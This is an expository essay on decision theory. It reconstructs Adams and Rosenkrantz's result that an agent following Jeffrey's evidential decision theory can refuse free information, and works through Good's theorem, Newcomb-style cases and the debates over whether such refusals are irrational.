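# The Adams–Rosenkrantz result: how evidential decision theory can refuse free information

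## Why free information should never hurt, and how Jeffrey values acts

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know every fact that bears on her choice. In its standard form, she assigns each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she values it. She then picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. It seems to follow that if she can learn something relevant for free before choosing, she should. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. In 1980, however, Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz showed that the result fails in one of the main versions of decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). An agent who follows Jeffrey's theory can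 assign negative value to free information, and so can have reason to pay to stay ignorant.

Jeffrey's theory is perhaps the most thorough statement of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. Its chief rival is causal decision theory (CDT), the view that she should consider only what the act would bring about, not what it merely indicates. If a rational agent never turns down free information, EDT has a problem, because an agent who follows it sometimes will. How serious the problem is depends on exactly what Good proved and what Jeffrey's formula measures.

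### Good's theorem

Good wrote his three-page note to answer a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells the puzzle with Ayer's example of a racehorse named Eclipse. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, the hypothesis that Eclipse will win has one probability relative to the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and perhaps another relative to that fact plus everything else a bettor knows. Both are correct as statements of logic, so Ayer asked why the bettor should go by the one that rests on more evidence. Good answered on practical grounds that an agent who maximizes expected utility can expect to choose at least as well with the extra evidence as without it.

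Others saw this before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s but never published it. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) credits the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson with publishing the idea first, since she argued along the same lines in the journal *Mind* in 1931. Leonard Savage gave another proof in the section on the value of observation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer published similar work in 1961, and Good acknowledged them.

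Good worked within Savage's framework, which keeps three things apart. States are ways the world might be that lie outside the agent's control. Outcomes are what she ultimately cares about. An act is a function that takes each state to an outcome, so that the act and the state together settle what she gets. Write Pr(K) for her probability that the state is K, and U(A & K) for the utility of doing A in state K. If she chooses now, she picks the best act by her present probabilities, and the value of her choice is

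**Now** = maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K) U(A & K),

where Σₖ adds up over the states and maxₐ takes the largest result among the acts.

Suppose instead that she first makes an observation, which will have exactly one of several results e. After a result, she conditionalizes: she adopts as her new probability for each state her old probability for it conditional on e, written Pr(K | e). Then she picks the best act by those new probabilities. She does not yet know which result she will get, so she averages over them:

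**Later** = Σₑ Pr(e) maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K | e) U(A & K).

To compare the two, put them in the same form. In the expression for Later, Pr(e) is a fixed non-negative number that does not vary with the act, so she can multiply by it before taking the maximum. Since Pr(e) times Pr(K | e) is just Pr(K & e), this gives

**Later** = Σₑ maxₐ Σₖ Pr(K & e) U(A & K).

In the expression for Now, the results are mutually exclusive and one of them must occur, so Pr(K) is the sum of Pr(K & e) over all of them:

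**Now** = maxₐ Σₑ Σₖ Pr(K & e) U(A & K).

The two lines now differ only in the order of the first two operations. Choosing now means finding the one act with the best total across all the results, while choosing later means finding the best act for each result and then adding. Let A* be the act she picks if she chooses now. For each result, the best act does at least as well as A*, because A* is one of the candidates. Adding over the results preserves this inequality, so Later is at least as great as Now. Later is strictly greater unless a single act is best whatever she observes.

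Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with an even-money bet on a horse called Red Rum. The bet pays a dollar if Red Rum wins and loses a dollar otherwise. The agent gives Red Rum a 0.5 chance of winning, so betting is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as not betting. A tipster then offers a free forecast. The agent thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and would put Red Rum's chance of winning at 0.8 after a forecast of a win and 0.2 after a forecast of a loss.

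| | Forecast of a win (probability 0.5) | Forecast of a loss (probability 0.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.3 | 0 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each forecast | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without the tip she must choose one row, and each row totals 0. With the tip she can take the better entry in each column, so the choice is worth 0.3, or thirty cents.

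None of this guarantees that she will actually do better. One time in five, a forecast of a win will lead her to bet on a losing horse. Pettigrew gives a case where true information does harm. The weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14, 6 or 1 respectively. Going out has an expected value of 7, so the agent stays in. If she learns that it is not raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so she goes out. If the day turns out windy, she gets 6 and would have done better not to know. But the theorem concerns her estimate before she finds out whether it is raining. At that point she expects 10 with probability two thirds and 8 with probability one third, which comes to about 9.3.

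Savage's sure-thing principle leads to the same conclusion with less algebra. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer an option on learning that a proposition is true, and would also prefer it on learning that the proposition is false, she should prefer it already. Once she has looked at the free information, she ranks the act she is about to choose at least as high as the act she would have chosen without looking, whatever she learns, so she has no reason to regret looking. Since she can foresee this for every possible result, she should be willing to look.

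### What Good takes for granted

Free information must require no money, and Ahmed and Salow also rule out information that takes time or makes you miss other opportunities. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) exclude the case of a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel you are reading, because knowing the ending changes how much you will enjoy the rest. The proof uses the same acts and the same utilities U(A & K) before and after the observation.

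The observation must also leave the state unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses up the match.

Good's expression for Later is also correct only if the agent is certain that she will conditionalize on what she sees and then choose the best act by her new probabilities. Skyrms imagines two agents who should not want to look. One is a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her conditionalize on the opposite of whatever she observes. The other is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act available.

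The theorem does not require strict conditionalization, which applies when an observation makes some proposition certain. Many observations only make a proposition more probable. Jeffrey had proposed a rule for such cases, probability kinematics, in which the agent shifts her probabilities for the propositions that the experience bears on directly and keeps her probabilities conditional on those propositions fixed. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free information still has no negative value for an agent who updates this way. Skyrms went further and dropped the details of the learning process. Roughly, it is enough that the agent now trusts her later opinion. For example, on the supposition that her final probability for a proposition will be 0.7, her present probability for it is 0.7. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021)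 extends the theorem to another rule, on which uncertain evidence takes the form of likelihood ratios.

Good's theorem is much less robust to changes in how the agent evaluates acts. Good weights the utilities of every act by the same probabilities Pr(K), which assumes that performing an act neither changes the probability of a state nor provides evidence about it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists this condition, act-state independence, among the theorem's requirements. Neth explicitly adopts it when restating Good's argument in *Rational Aversion to Information*, and notes that Adams and Rosenkrantz studied what happens without it. The condition is part of the set-up in Savage's theory, but Jeffrey built his theory to do without it.

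### Jeffrey's measure of value

The attraction of doing without it is easiest to see in a case where the condition plainly fails. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values the possible outcomes like this:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, since she has more fun. If she gives "pass" the same probability in each row, she will conclude that she should not study, however much she wants to pass. This is a mistake, because studying makes passing more likely. In Savage's framework, she would have to start again with states that her choice does not affect.

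Jeffrey lets her keep the table and change the weights. For each act she uses the probability of the state *given that act*:

**V(A)** = Σₖ Pr(K | A) V(A & K).

If her chance of passing is 0.9 when she studies and 0.2 when she does not, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

V measures news value, or how good it would be to learn that A is true. Jeffrey drew no basic distinction between acts, states and outcomes, treating them all as propositions to which both probabilities and V apply. The formula gives an act the same value however the agent divides up the possibilities, provided that the states K are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. To apply it, she needs only her probabilities and her values. As Jeffrey intended, the formula contains no causal notion, which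 has obvious appeal for anyone who shares Bertrand Russell's suspicion that talk of causes is hopelessly muddled.

The price is that Pr(K | A) can exceed Pr(K) for two quite different reasons. Performing A may help to bring K about, as studying helps to bring about a pass. Or A may be a symptomatic act, one that is evidence for a state that it does nothing to cause. Jeffrey's formula treats both alike. Causal decision theorists want to count only the influence of the act, and in its simplest form their formula is

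**U(A)** = Σₖ Pr(K) U(A & K),

where the states K must now be matters over which the agent's choice has no causal influence. Versions differ in how they handle the causal part. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, for instance, weight each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent were to perform the act. The simple formula has the same shape as Savage's, with one set of weights for all acts, and this is what allowed Skyrms to carry Good's proof over to CDT.

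### Newcomb's problem

When acts are not symptomatic, EDT and CDT generally agree. The student should study under either theory, once the causal theorist has chosen suitable states. The standard case in which they disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box that holds £1,000 and an opaque box. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

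*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the figures for an agent who values money in proportion to its amount. Suppose that she is 95% confident that the million is there if she takes one box, and 5% confident that it is there if she takes both. By Jeffrey's formula:

- taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000;
- taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

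So EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin. For the causal calculation, let p be her probability that the million is there, whatever she does. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is £1,000 more for every value of p, so CDT favours taking both.

Defenders of taking one box point out that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Defenders of taking both reply that the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both whether it was full or empty. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years. Both sides accept that taking one box is good news about the opaque box but has no effect on what is in it.

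### Other ways for the theorem to fail

Jeffrey's agent can have exact probabilities, learn exactly what happened and trust herself to update correctly, and still refuse free information. Other known failures of Good's theorem involve dropping one of those conditions or expected utility itself. Bradley and Steele consider an agent whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. Learning which of two urns a marble will come from can change her probability of winning a favourable bet from exactly one half to the whole range between zero and one. If she judges each option by its worst case, she will then decline the bet. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that such losses occur only when the agent does not have the option of ignoring the signal. Ahmed and Salow explain that certain kinds of risk aversion that conflict with expected utility theory also lead to refusals,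 and that inexact observation can too. In their example of inexact observation, a glance at an unmarked dial narrows the pointer to three adjacent positions. If the true position is odd, two of the three are even, so the glance favours the wrong bet. Neth's argument requires only that the agent give some probability to failing to conditionalize.

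## What Adams and Rosenkrantz showed, and which step of the proof fails

Adams and Rosenkrantz published their result in *Theory and Decision* as *Applying the Jeffrey Decision Model to Rational Betting and Information Acquisition*. The paper's references, listed on PhilArchive, cover both subjects in the title. They include Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* for the decision model and Good's note for the theorem about information. They also include Savage's book, Zoltan Domotor's axioms for Jeffrey's utilities, and the 1978 paper in which Gibbard and Harper set out their version of CDT. Much of the rest concerns betting, including a 1962 paper by Adams and several works on Dutch books.

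A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee one side a profit. In *Coherence*, Skyrms describes a bookie who buys and sells contracts on a horse race. His price is one ounce of gold for a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, one ounce for the same contract on Molly, and four ounces for a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A bettor can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell him the combined one for four, and be two ounces ahead whoever wins. The bookie's prices break the laws of probability, and the classical Dutch book argument concludes that degrees of belief should obey those laws.

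If the argument is about actual bookmaking, it assumes that a bookie's prices match his degrees of belief, and Skyrms points out that they need not. A bookie who knows something about his customers may do best to post odds far from what he believes. In an extreme case, he may know that his only customer would take the opposite side of each bet in the Dutch book, giving him a sure profit. Skyrms cites Adams and Rosenkrantz for less trivial cases.

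Suppose an agent cares only about money and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if some proposition p is true. By Jeffrey's formula, buying the ticket at price x is worth Pr(p | she buys) − x. The most she should pay is therefore her probability for p *given that she buys*, which may differ from her unconditional probability for p. If she regards her buying as evidence for p, she may think p only 50% likely and still be willing to pay 60 cents. Acquiring information is also an act, so it too can be evidence about other things.

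Writers on the value of evidence cite the paper's other half. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms cites it, along with a 1982 work of his own, for the claim that Good's theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) lists it among the works showing that EDT can violate the theorem when the act of learning is symptomatic. Maher (1990) includes it in the references of *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, which addresses the same question for CDT. These works report Adams and Rosenkrantz's conclusion but not their argument, so the derivation below is a reconstruction. The examples are not theirs either; the Newcomb variant is due to Skyrms, and the medical case is hypothetical.

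### Where the proof breaks

Let L be the act of looking first, and let A be any act that the agent could perform straight away, without looking. The possible results e describe what she would see if she looked, such as "the box is full" or "the box is empty". One of them is true whether or not she looks, so she can use them to divide up the possibilities in Jeffrey's formula:

**V(A)** = Σₑ Pr(e | A) V(A & e).

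If she looks, she will see one of the results and then choose the act that is best in light of it. The value of looking is therefore

**V(L)** = Σₑ Pr(e | L) maxₐ V(A & e).

Wells uses an equivalent formula in *Evidence and Rationalization*. The formula assumes, as Good did, that the agent is certain to conditionalize and then choose the best act. It also assumes that an act has the same value given e whether or not she has looked.

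In Good's proof, the expressions for choosing now and choosing later differed only in the order of adding and maximizing. Here they also differ in their weights. The value of choosing now is

**Now** = maxₐ Σₑ Pr(e | A) V(A & e),

and the weight Pr(e | A) changes with the act. In the bet on Red Rum, each forecast had a probability of 0.5 whether the agent was going to bet or not. That allowed her to take the better entry in each column and be sure that the total would match or beat either row. If every row has its own probabilities, she has no such assurance.

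Part of the proof survives. Let A* again be the act she would choose without looking. For each result, the best act is still at least as good as A*. The trouble comes when she adds over the results, because the sum for looking uses the weights Pr(e | L) while the sum for A* uses Pr(e | A*). A little algebra separates the two effects:

V(L) − V(A\*) = Σₑ Pr(e | L) [maxₐ V(A & e) − V(A\* & e)] + Σₑ [Pr(e | L) − Pr(e | A\*)] V(A\* & e).

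The first sum is the gain from using the information, which is never negative. In Good's proof, this gain is the whole difference between looking and not looking. The second sum is the difference in news, or how much better or worse the results are likely to be if she looks than if she does A* without looking. When this difference is negative and outweighs the gain from using the information, Jeffrey's agent refuses to look.

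Savage's assumption that acts and states are independent makes the difference in news zero, which is why Good's algebra has no such term.

### When the theorem still holds

An evidential decision theorist can recover Good's theorem by adding two conditions. The first is equal weights: for every act A that she could perform without looking, and every result e, Pr(e | A) = Pr(e | L). The other is unchanged values: for every act and result, V(A & e) is the same after looking as it would have been without looking. The proof is then short:

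V(A\*) = Σₑ Pr(e | A\*) V(A\* & e)

= Σₑ Pr(e | L) V(A\* & e), by equal weights,

≤ Σₑ Pr(e | L) maxₐ V(A & e), since A\* is one of the acts in the maximum,

= V(L), by unchanged values.

Looking is strictly better if there is some chance the result would make another act better than A*. The proof uses the equal-weights condition only for A*, so the theorem still holds if the condition fails for some inferior act.

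Unchanged values covers more than the spoiled novel. Suppose a medical test sometimes misses an illness, and people who take the test are more often ill than people who do not. Among people who test negative or would have done so, those who took the test are then more likely to be ill. Going untreated is therefore worse in expectation for them, even though testing did not affect anyone's health.

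In many ordinary problems both conditions hold, and EDT values information as CDT does. Wells describes an agent facing two opaque boxes, one of which contains $100. The agent is 75% confident that the money is in box A. Taking A without looking is worth $75. If she can look inside A first, she is certain to get the money, so looking is worth $100 on either theory.

The conditions are also weaker than the independence of acts and states that Good needed, as another of Wells's cases shows. A student deciding whether to study can first consult a trustworthy record of which earlier students studied and which of them passed. Suppose she has the same values and probabilities as the student in the earlier example, and is 80% confident that the record will show pass rates of 97.5% for those who studied and 10% for those who did not. She is 20% confident that it will show a 60% pass rate for both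 groups. Weighted by her confidence, these rates average to her original chances of passing, 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not.

| | Large benefit (probability 0.8) | No benefit (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.775 | −2.6 | 0.1 |
| Don't study | −1.3 | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Read the record, then choose | 0.775 | 2.2 | 1.06 |

Her own studying strongly affects whether she passes, so acts and states are not independent if the states are "pass" and "fail". But whether she studies is no evidence about what the record shows about other people, so the weights at the top of the table are the same for every row, and she should read the record.

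### Newcomb's problem with a peek

Equal weights fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Skyrms uses to show that EDT can refuse free information. Before choosing, the agent may look inside the opaque box. The experimenter warns her that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Wells calls a version of the case "Viewcomb".

Take a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. If she does not look, her options are worth

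- 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 for taking one box;
- 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 for taking both.

So without looking she takes one box.

Now suppose she looks and sees the million. Taking one box would give her $1,000,000 and taking both would give her $1,001,000, so she takes both. If she sees that the box is empty, taking one box would give her nothing and taking both would give her $1,000, so again she takes both. Before she looked, taking one box was evidence that the million was there, but once she has seen what is in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

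She can foresee that if she peeks she will take both boxes, and people who take both boxes find the million only 10% of the time. Peeking is therefore worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, exactly as much as taking both boxes unseen. She would pay up to $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000 to avoid peeking.

The formula for V(L) − V(A*) shows that the loss comes from the difference in news. Whatever she sees, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, so the gain from using the information is $1,000. But the probability of the million is 0.1 if she peeks and 0.9 if she takes one box unseen, so the difference in news is (0.1 − 0.9) × $1,000,000 = −$800,000. Adding the two gives V(L) − V(A*) = −$799,000.

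The predictor can be much less accurate than this. At an accuracy of 60%, which Skyrms takes as a lower bound, the agent expects $600,000 from taking one box without looking and $401,000 from looking first. With these prizes, the agent will refuse to look if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Savage's sure-thing principle also fails here. The agent would prefer to take both boxes if she learned that the opaque box was full, and also if she learned that it was empty, but she prefers to take only one while she does not know. The principle, as Savage used it, presupposes that her choice has no bearing on whether the box is full. On Jeffrey's theory it does, because her choice is evidence about the contents of the box.

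### A test that is itself bad news

In the Newcomb case, the agent wants to avoid peeking because of what she will do afterwards. But an agent who follows EDT can refuse information even when her later choice isn't evidence of anything.

In one example, the early stages of an illness make people vaguely uneasy about their health and so more inclined to get tested. The test is free, painless and always right, and it has no effect on whether anyone is ill. An agent who applies the statistics to herself gives herself a 0.3 chance of being ill if she takes the test and 0.1 if she does not. Whether she then accepts treatment gives her no further evidence about whether she is ill. She values untreated illness at −100, treated illness at −81, needless treatment at −1, and being healthy and untreated at 0.

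| | If ill | If healthy | Probability of illness | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then treat only if ill | −81 | 0 | 0.3 | −24.3 |
| Treat without testing | −81 | −1 | 0.1 | −9 |
| Neither test nor treat | −100 | 0 | 0.1 | −10 |

If she is ill, testing leads to the same treatment she would have chosen without it. If she is healthy, testing spares her that treatment. Testing therefore does at least as well as either alternative in both columns. If she used a single probability of illness p for every row, testing would beat treatment without a test by 1 − p. But Jeffrey's formula gives her a higher probability of illness in the first row than in the others, so she prefers treatment without a test (−9) to testing (−24.3).

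Here she gains 0.7 from using the information, because she has a 0.7 chance of finding that she is healthy, in which case she gains 1 by skipping treatment. The difference in news is (0.3 − 0.1) × (−81) + (0.7 − 0.9) × (−1) = −16. The sum is −15.3, which equals −24.3 − (−9).

Reversing the correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose healthy people are more likely to get tested, so that her chance of illness is 0.1 if she takes the test and 0.3 if she does not. Testing is now worth −8.1, and her best option without it is treatment, worth −25. She would give up as much as 16.9 to be tested, although the information accounts for only 0.9 of that. She would even give up something for a test whose result she planned to ignore. The failure of this step in Good's proof can therefore lead an evidential decision theorist to give up too much for information as well as to refuse it.

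### Bad news from looking and bad news from the later choice

In both examples, the probabilities of the results given that the agent looks differ from their probabilities given the act she would choose without looking. Looking is a symptomatic act in both, but it gets its significance differently in each, as we can see by holding the later choice fixed.

If the agent in Newcomb's problem peeked and then took one box whatever she saw, the probability that the million is there would be 0.9, because the predictor is as accurate for people who do this as for anyone else. This plan would be worth $900,000, the same as taking one box without peeking. Peeking is bad news only because she will in fact take both boxes afterwards.

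If the patient likewise takes the test and then accepts treatment whatever the result, this is worth 0.3 × (−81) + 0.7 × (−1) = −25, compared with −9 for the same treatment without the test. Her treatment is the same in both cases, so the loss of 16 by Jeffrey's measure comes from the bad news of taking the test at all.

The difference matters to an agent who can commit herself in advance. If she could guarantee that she would take one box after the peek, she would have no reason to pay to avoid looking, though she would gain nothing by looking either. A commitment would not help the patient, because accepting treatment only if she is ill is already her best plan after the test, and no promise about treatment would change what her taking the test indicates.

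## Whether refusing free information counts against evidential decision theory

Philosophers often use the failure of Good's theorem as an argument against EDT, as Wells notes. In its simplest form, the argument is:

1. A rational agent never pays to avoid free information.
2. An agent who follows EDT sometimes pays to avoid it.
3. Therefore, an agent who follows EDT is sometimes irrational.

Wells doubts that this helps decide between EDT and CDT, because Maher showed that an agent who follows CDT can refuse free information too. The argument is therefore a poor reason to prefer CDT, but it could still be sound, and then both theories would be wrong. A defender of EDT has to reject one of the premises. Some deny that a self-aware agent who follows EDT would refuse free information, while others accept that she would but argue that she would be right to.

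### Knowing one's own inclinations

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that EDT does not really favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) summarize his reasoning in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. The agent's beliefs and desires explain both the prediction and her choice, and she can feel their pull, which philosophers call a "tickle", before she acts. Once she has noticed it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The million is then equally probable whether she takes one box or both, so she should take both. She also has no reason to avoid a peek, because the equal-weights condition holds again.

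This works well for the medical test, where unease links the illness to getting tested. If the agent can tell how uneasy she is, and the illness affects her decision in no other way, she learns nothing more about her health from deciding to take the test. Suppose her chance of illness given her unease alone is 0.3. Testing is still worth −24.3, but treatment without a test is now worth −25 and doing neither is worth −30, so she takes the test.

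Newcomb's problem is harder for Eells's defence, because the predictor may have relied on a feature of the agent that she cannot detect by introspection. Her choice could then be evidence about the prediction even after she has noticed every tickle. Isaacs and Levinstein think it is unclear whether the defence succeeds there.

Jeffrey explored a related defence, which limits the agent to ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that she has decided to perform it. If she has decided to take one box, and this decision already tells her everything her act could tell her about the prediction, then taking both boxes would bring an extra $1,000 without changing the probability of the million. Only taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable.

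Skyrms doubts that the decision has this effect but grants it for the sake of argument. He objects that the agent can discover that an act is unratifiable only by treating her provisional decision as new information, updating on it and recalculating. Whether she should do that depends on the value of the information, and an agent who follows EDT may conclude that she should not. If the predictor is just as accurate about people who reconsider, reconsidering is as bad as peeking, because she knows it will lead her to take both boxes. EDT then implies that she should pay up to $799,000 to avoid checking whether her choice is ratifiable.

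Skyrms concludes that requiring agents to choose ratifiable acts is inconsistent with EDT. An agent who follows CDT is in a better position because Good's theorem gives her a reason to use whatever she learns while deliberating, provided that doing so is free and still lets her reach a decision.

Eells's defence partly survives this objection. People often notice their inclinations without choosing to. If the agent already knows hers, her probabilities reflect that knowledge and she can apply Jeffrey's formula to them as usual. But EDT gives her no reason to seek out such knowledge when she lacks it. To extend this defence to every case of refusal, EDT's defenders would have to show that the correlation between act and state always runs through something that agents cannot help noticing. That is a psychological claim, and decision theory does not guarantee it.

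### Disagreeing with a better-informed self

If some refusals remain, the argument depends on whether they are irrational. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) defends the principle that it is irrational to make a choice you can already tell you will regret, which would make these refusals irrational. His precise version, Weak Desire Reflection, says that if an agent's view of her options changes only because she conditionalizes on new evidence, the value she now gives an option should equal the value she expects to give it later.

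His example is a small Newcomb problem. Box B contains $1, and Mary may take box A alone or both boxes. A 90% reliable predictor put $10 in box A if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left box A empty. By Jeffrey's formula, taking A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on her choice, she sees what is in the boxes. By then she is no longer certain what she typed. The last column below is based on the assumption that she initially thought she was equally likely to choose either option, which makes the $10 equally likely to be there or not.

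| | Value now | Later, if A is empty | Later, if A holds $10 | Average later value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Take both | 2 | 1 | 11 | 6 |

Whatever Mary sees, she will hope that she typed "both", and she can foresee this while she still prefers A by 9 to 2. Her present preference differs from her later hope because it depends on conditional probabilities. If she updates by conditionalization, her present probability that the $10 is there equals the average of her possible later ones. Her probability for it *given that she takes A* need not equal the average of its later values, and here it is 0.9 now and 0.5 on average later. A causal decision theorist uses the unconditional probability, so she values A at 5 and "both" at 6 from the start.

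Arntzenius supports the principle by imagining a friend who shares your probabilities and values. The friend learns something you do not know and may advise you, but may not tell you what it is. Surely you should follow the friend's advice, and your later self is in the same position as this friend.

An evidential decision theorist can reply that this friend's advice would be useless to Mary. She knows before he looks that he will say "take both", so hearing it tells her nothing about the box. She also regards following his advice as evidence that the box is empty. The analogy will convince people who already think this evidence should not affect her choice, but whether it should is the point in dispute. The analogy does show that her position is odd, because she disagrees with every better-informed version of herself.

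Wells thinks that the Switch Problem, where EDT permits an agent to look, is worse for EDT. The paper opens with a student who would like a good excuse not to study. Reading earlier students' results might give her one, but she cannot be sure in advance, and it would be strange if she could find an investigation that was certain to. In Newcomb's problem, peeking changes what EDT favours, but EDT also recommends against peeking, so its advice is at least stable. EDT cannot be defended this way in the Switch Problem, because there it allows the agent to look.

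In the Switch Problem, Sue must take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. A predictor whom she regards as practically infallible has forecast her choice and tossed a coin to decide whether to put the money in the box she would take or in the other one. A second coin helped to determine the positions of a red switch and a green switch. Sue may look at one switch before choosing. For each forecast, the four arrangements are equally likely:

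| Forecast | Money | Red switch | Green switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | on | on |
| A | A | off | on |
| A | B | off | on |
| A | B | off | off |
| B | B | on | on |
| B | B | on | off |
| B | A | on | off |
| B | A | off | off |

Without looking, either box is worth 50. Suppose Sue looks at the red switch and finds it on. If she takes A, the forecast was A, and the only row that fits has the money in A, so A is worth 100. If she takes B, three rows fit and two have the money in B, so B is worth about 67. If the red switch is off, A is worth about 33 and B is worth nothing. EDT therefore requires her to take A whether the red switch is on or off. By the same reasoning, if she looks at the green switch, she must take B. Looking at the red switch is worth ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 33⅓ = 50, and so is looking at the green one. EDT therefore permits all four options, and the switch Sue chooses to look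 at determines which box EDT will require her to take.

Wells imagines that Sue has a partner, Lu, who shares her winnings but speaks a different language. Sue looks at one switch and Lu at the other, and they end up fighting over which box to take, as both could have predicted. By contrast, if Sue follows CDT and starts out equally likely to take either box, she values each box at 50 whatever she sees.

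The case does not directly support the first premise, because Sue refuses no information and loses nothing in expectation by looking. Wells also concedes that there is no general proof that manipulating one's own requirements in this way is irrational. But the case shows that EDT's advice can depend on the agent's choice of evidence in a way unrelated to finding the money.

### Whether those who look end up worse off

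Defenders of EDT can answer the first premise by comparing average winnings. In the Newcomb case, people who peek average $101,000, while people who take one box without peeking average $900,000. An agent who wants money and knows these averages seems to have an excellent reason not to peek. This is a version of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (Ahmed and Price 2012) describes as the best-known argument for EDT. The argument relies on everyone being able to know in advance which choice has the better average return.

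Causal decision theorists reply that the comparison is unfair because those who peek mostly face empty boxes. Among people with a full box, those who peek and take both leave with $1,001,000, while those who take one box leave with $1,000,000. Among people with an empty box, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument to telling people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the defender of taking both boxes concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not the wealth she has. By that standard, a comparison of peeking with taking one box unseen should count the $1,000 gain from using the information and ignore the $800,000 difference in news value.

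Arntzenius also tried to turn the argument against EDT, with cases in which people who follow it predictably do worse. One involves a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will win or lose her bets. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent. Another, as Schwarz reports, is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. This gives the agent the same information as a peek into the opaque box, but she cannot refuse it. An agent who follows EDT takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she will usually see an empty one. Someone who would take one box whatever she saw would usually see the million. If average wealth is the test, both EDT and CDT fail it here.

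Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case in which, they argue, following EDT brings no benefit. They want to vindicate David Lewis's 1981 charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They do not think Newcomb's problem can do so, because some other theories favour taking one box without treating acts as news. They find paying to avoid a peek more troublesome, but even there the agent benefits, because her payment prevents a later choice that she now considers a mistake.

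In their case, kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

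If John does not pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, it is about 0.867, because paying is evidence that he also pays in the other round, and therefore that he may have rigged this red light. He pays at most $2 in total, so by Jeffrey's formula he should pay as long as avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

Counting red lights shows what the money buys. Imagine 200 prisoners who never pay and 200 who always do, with 100 in each group destined for torture. On average:

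| | Red lights seen by those who face torture | Red lights seen by those who will go free | Share seen by those who face torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 180 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Always pay | 189 | 29 | 0.867 |

Paying produces more red lights, which makes each one slightly less bad news, but it doesn't save anyone from torture. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT in this case, since people who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't and have less money.

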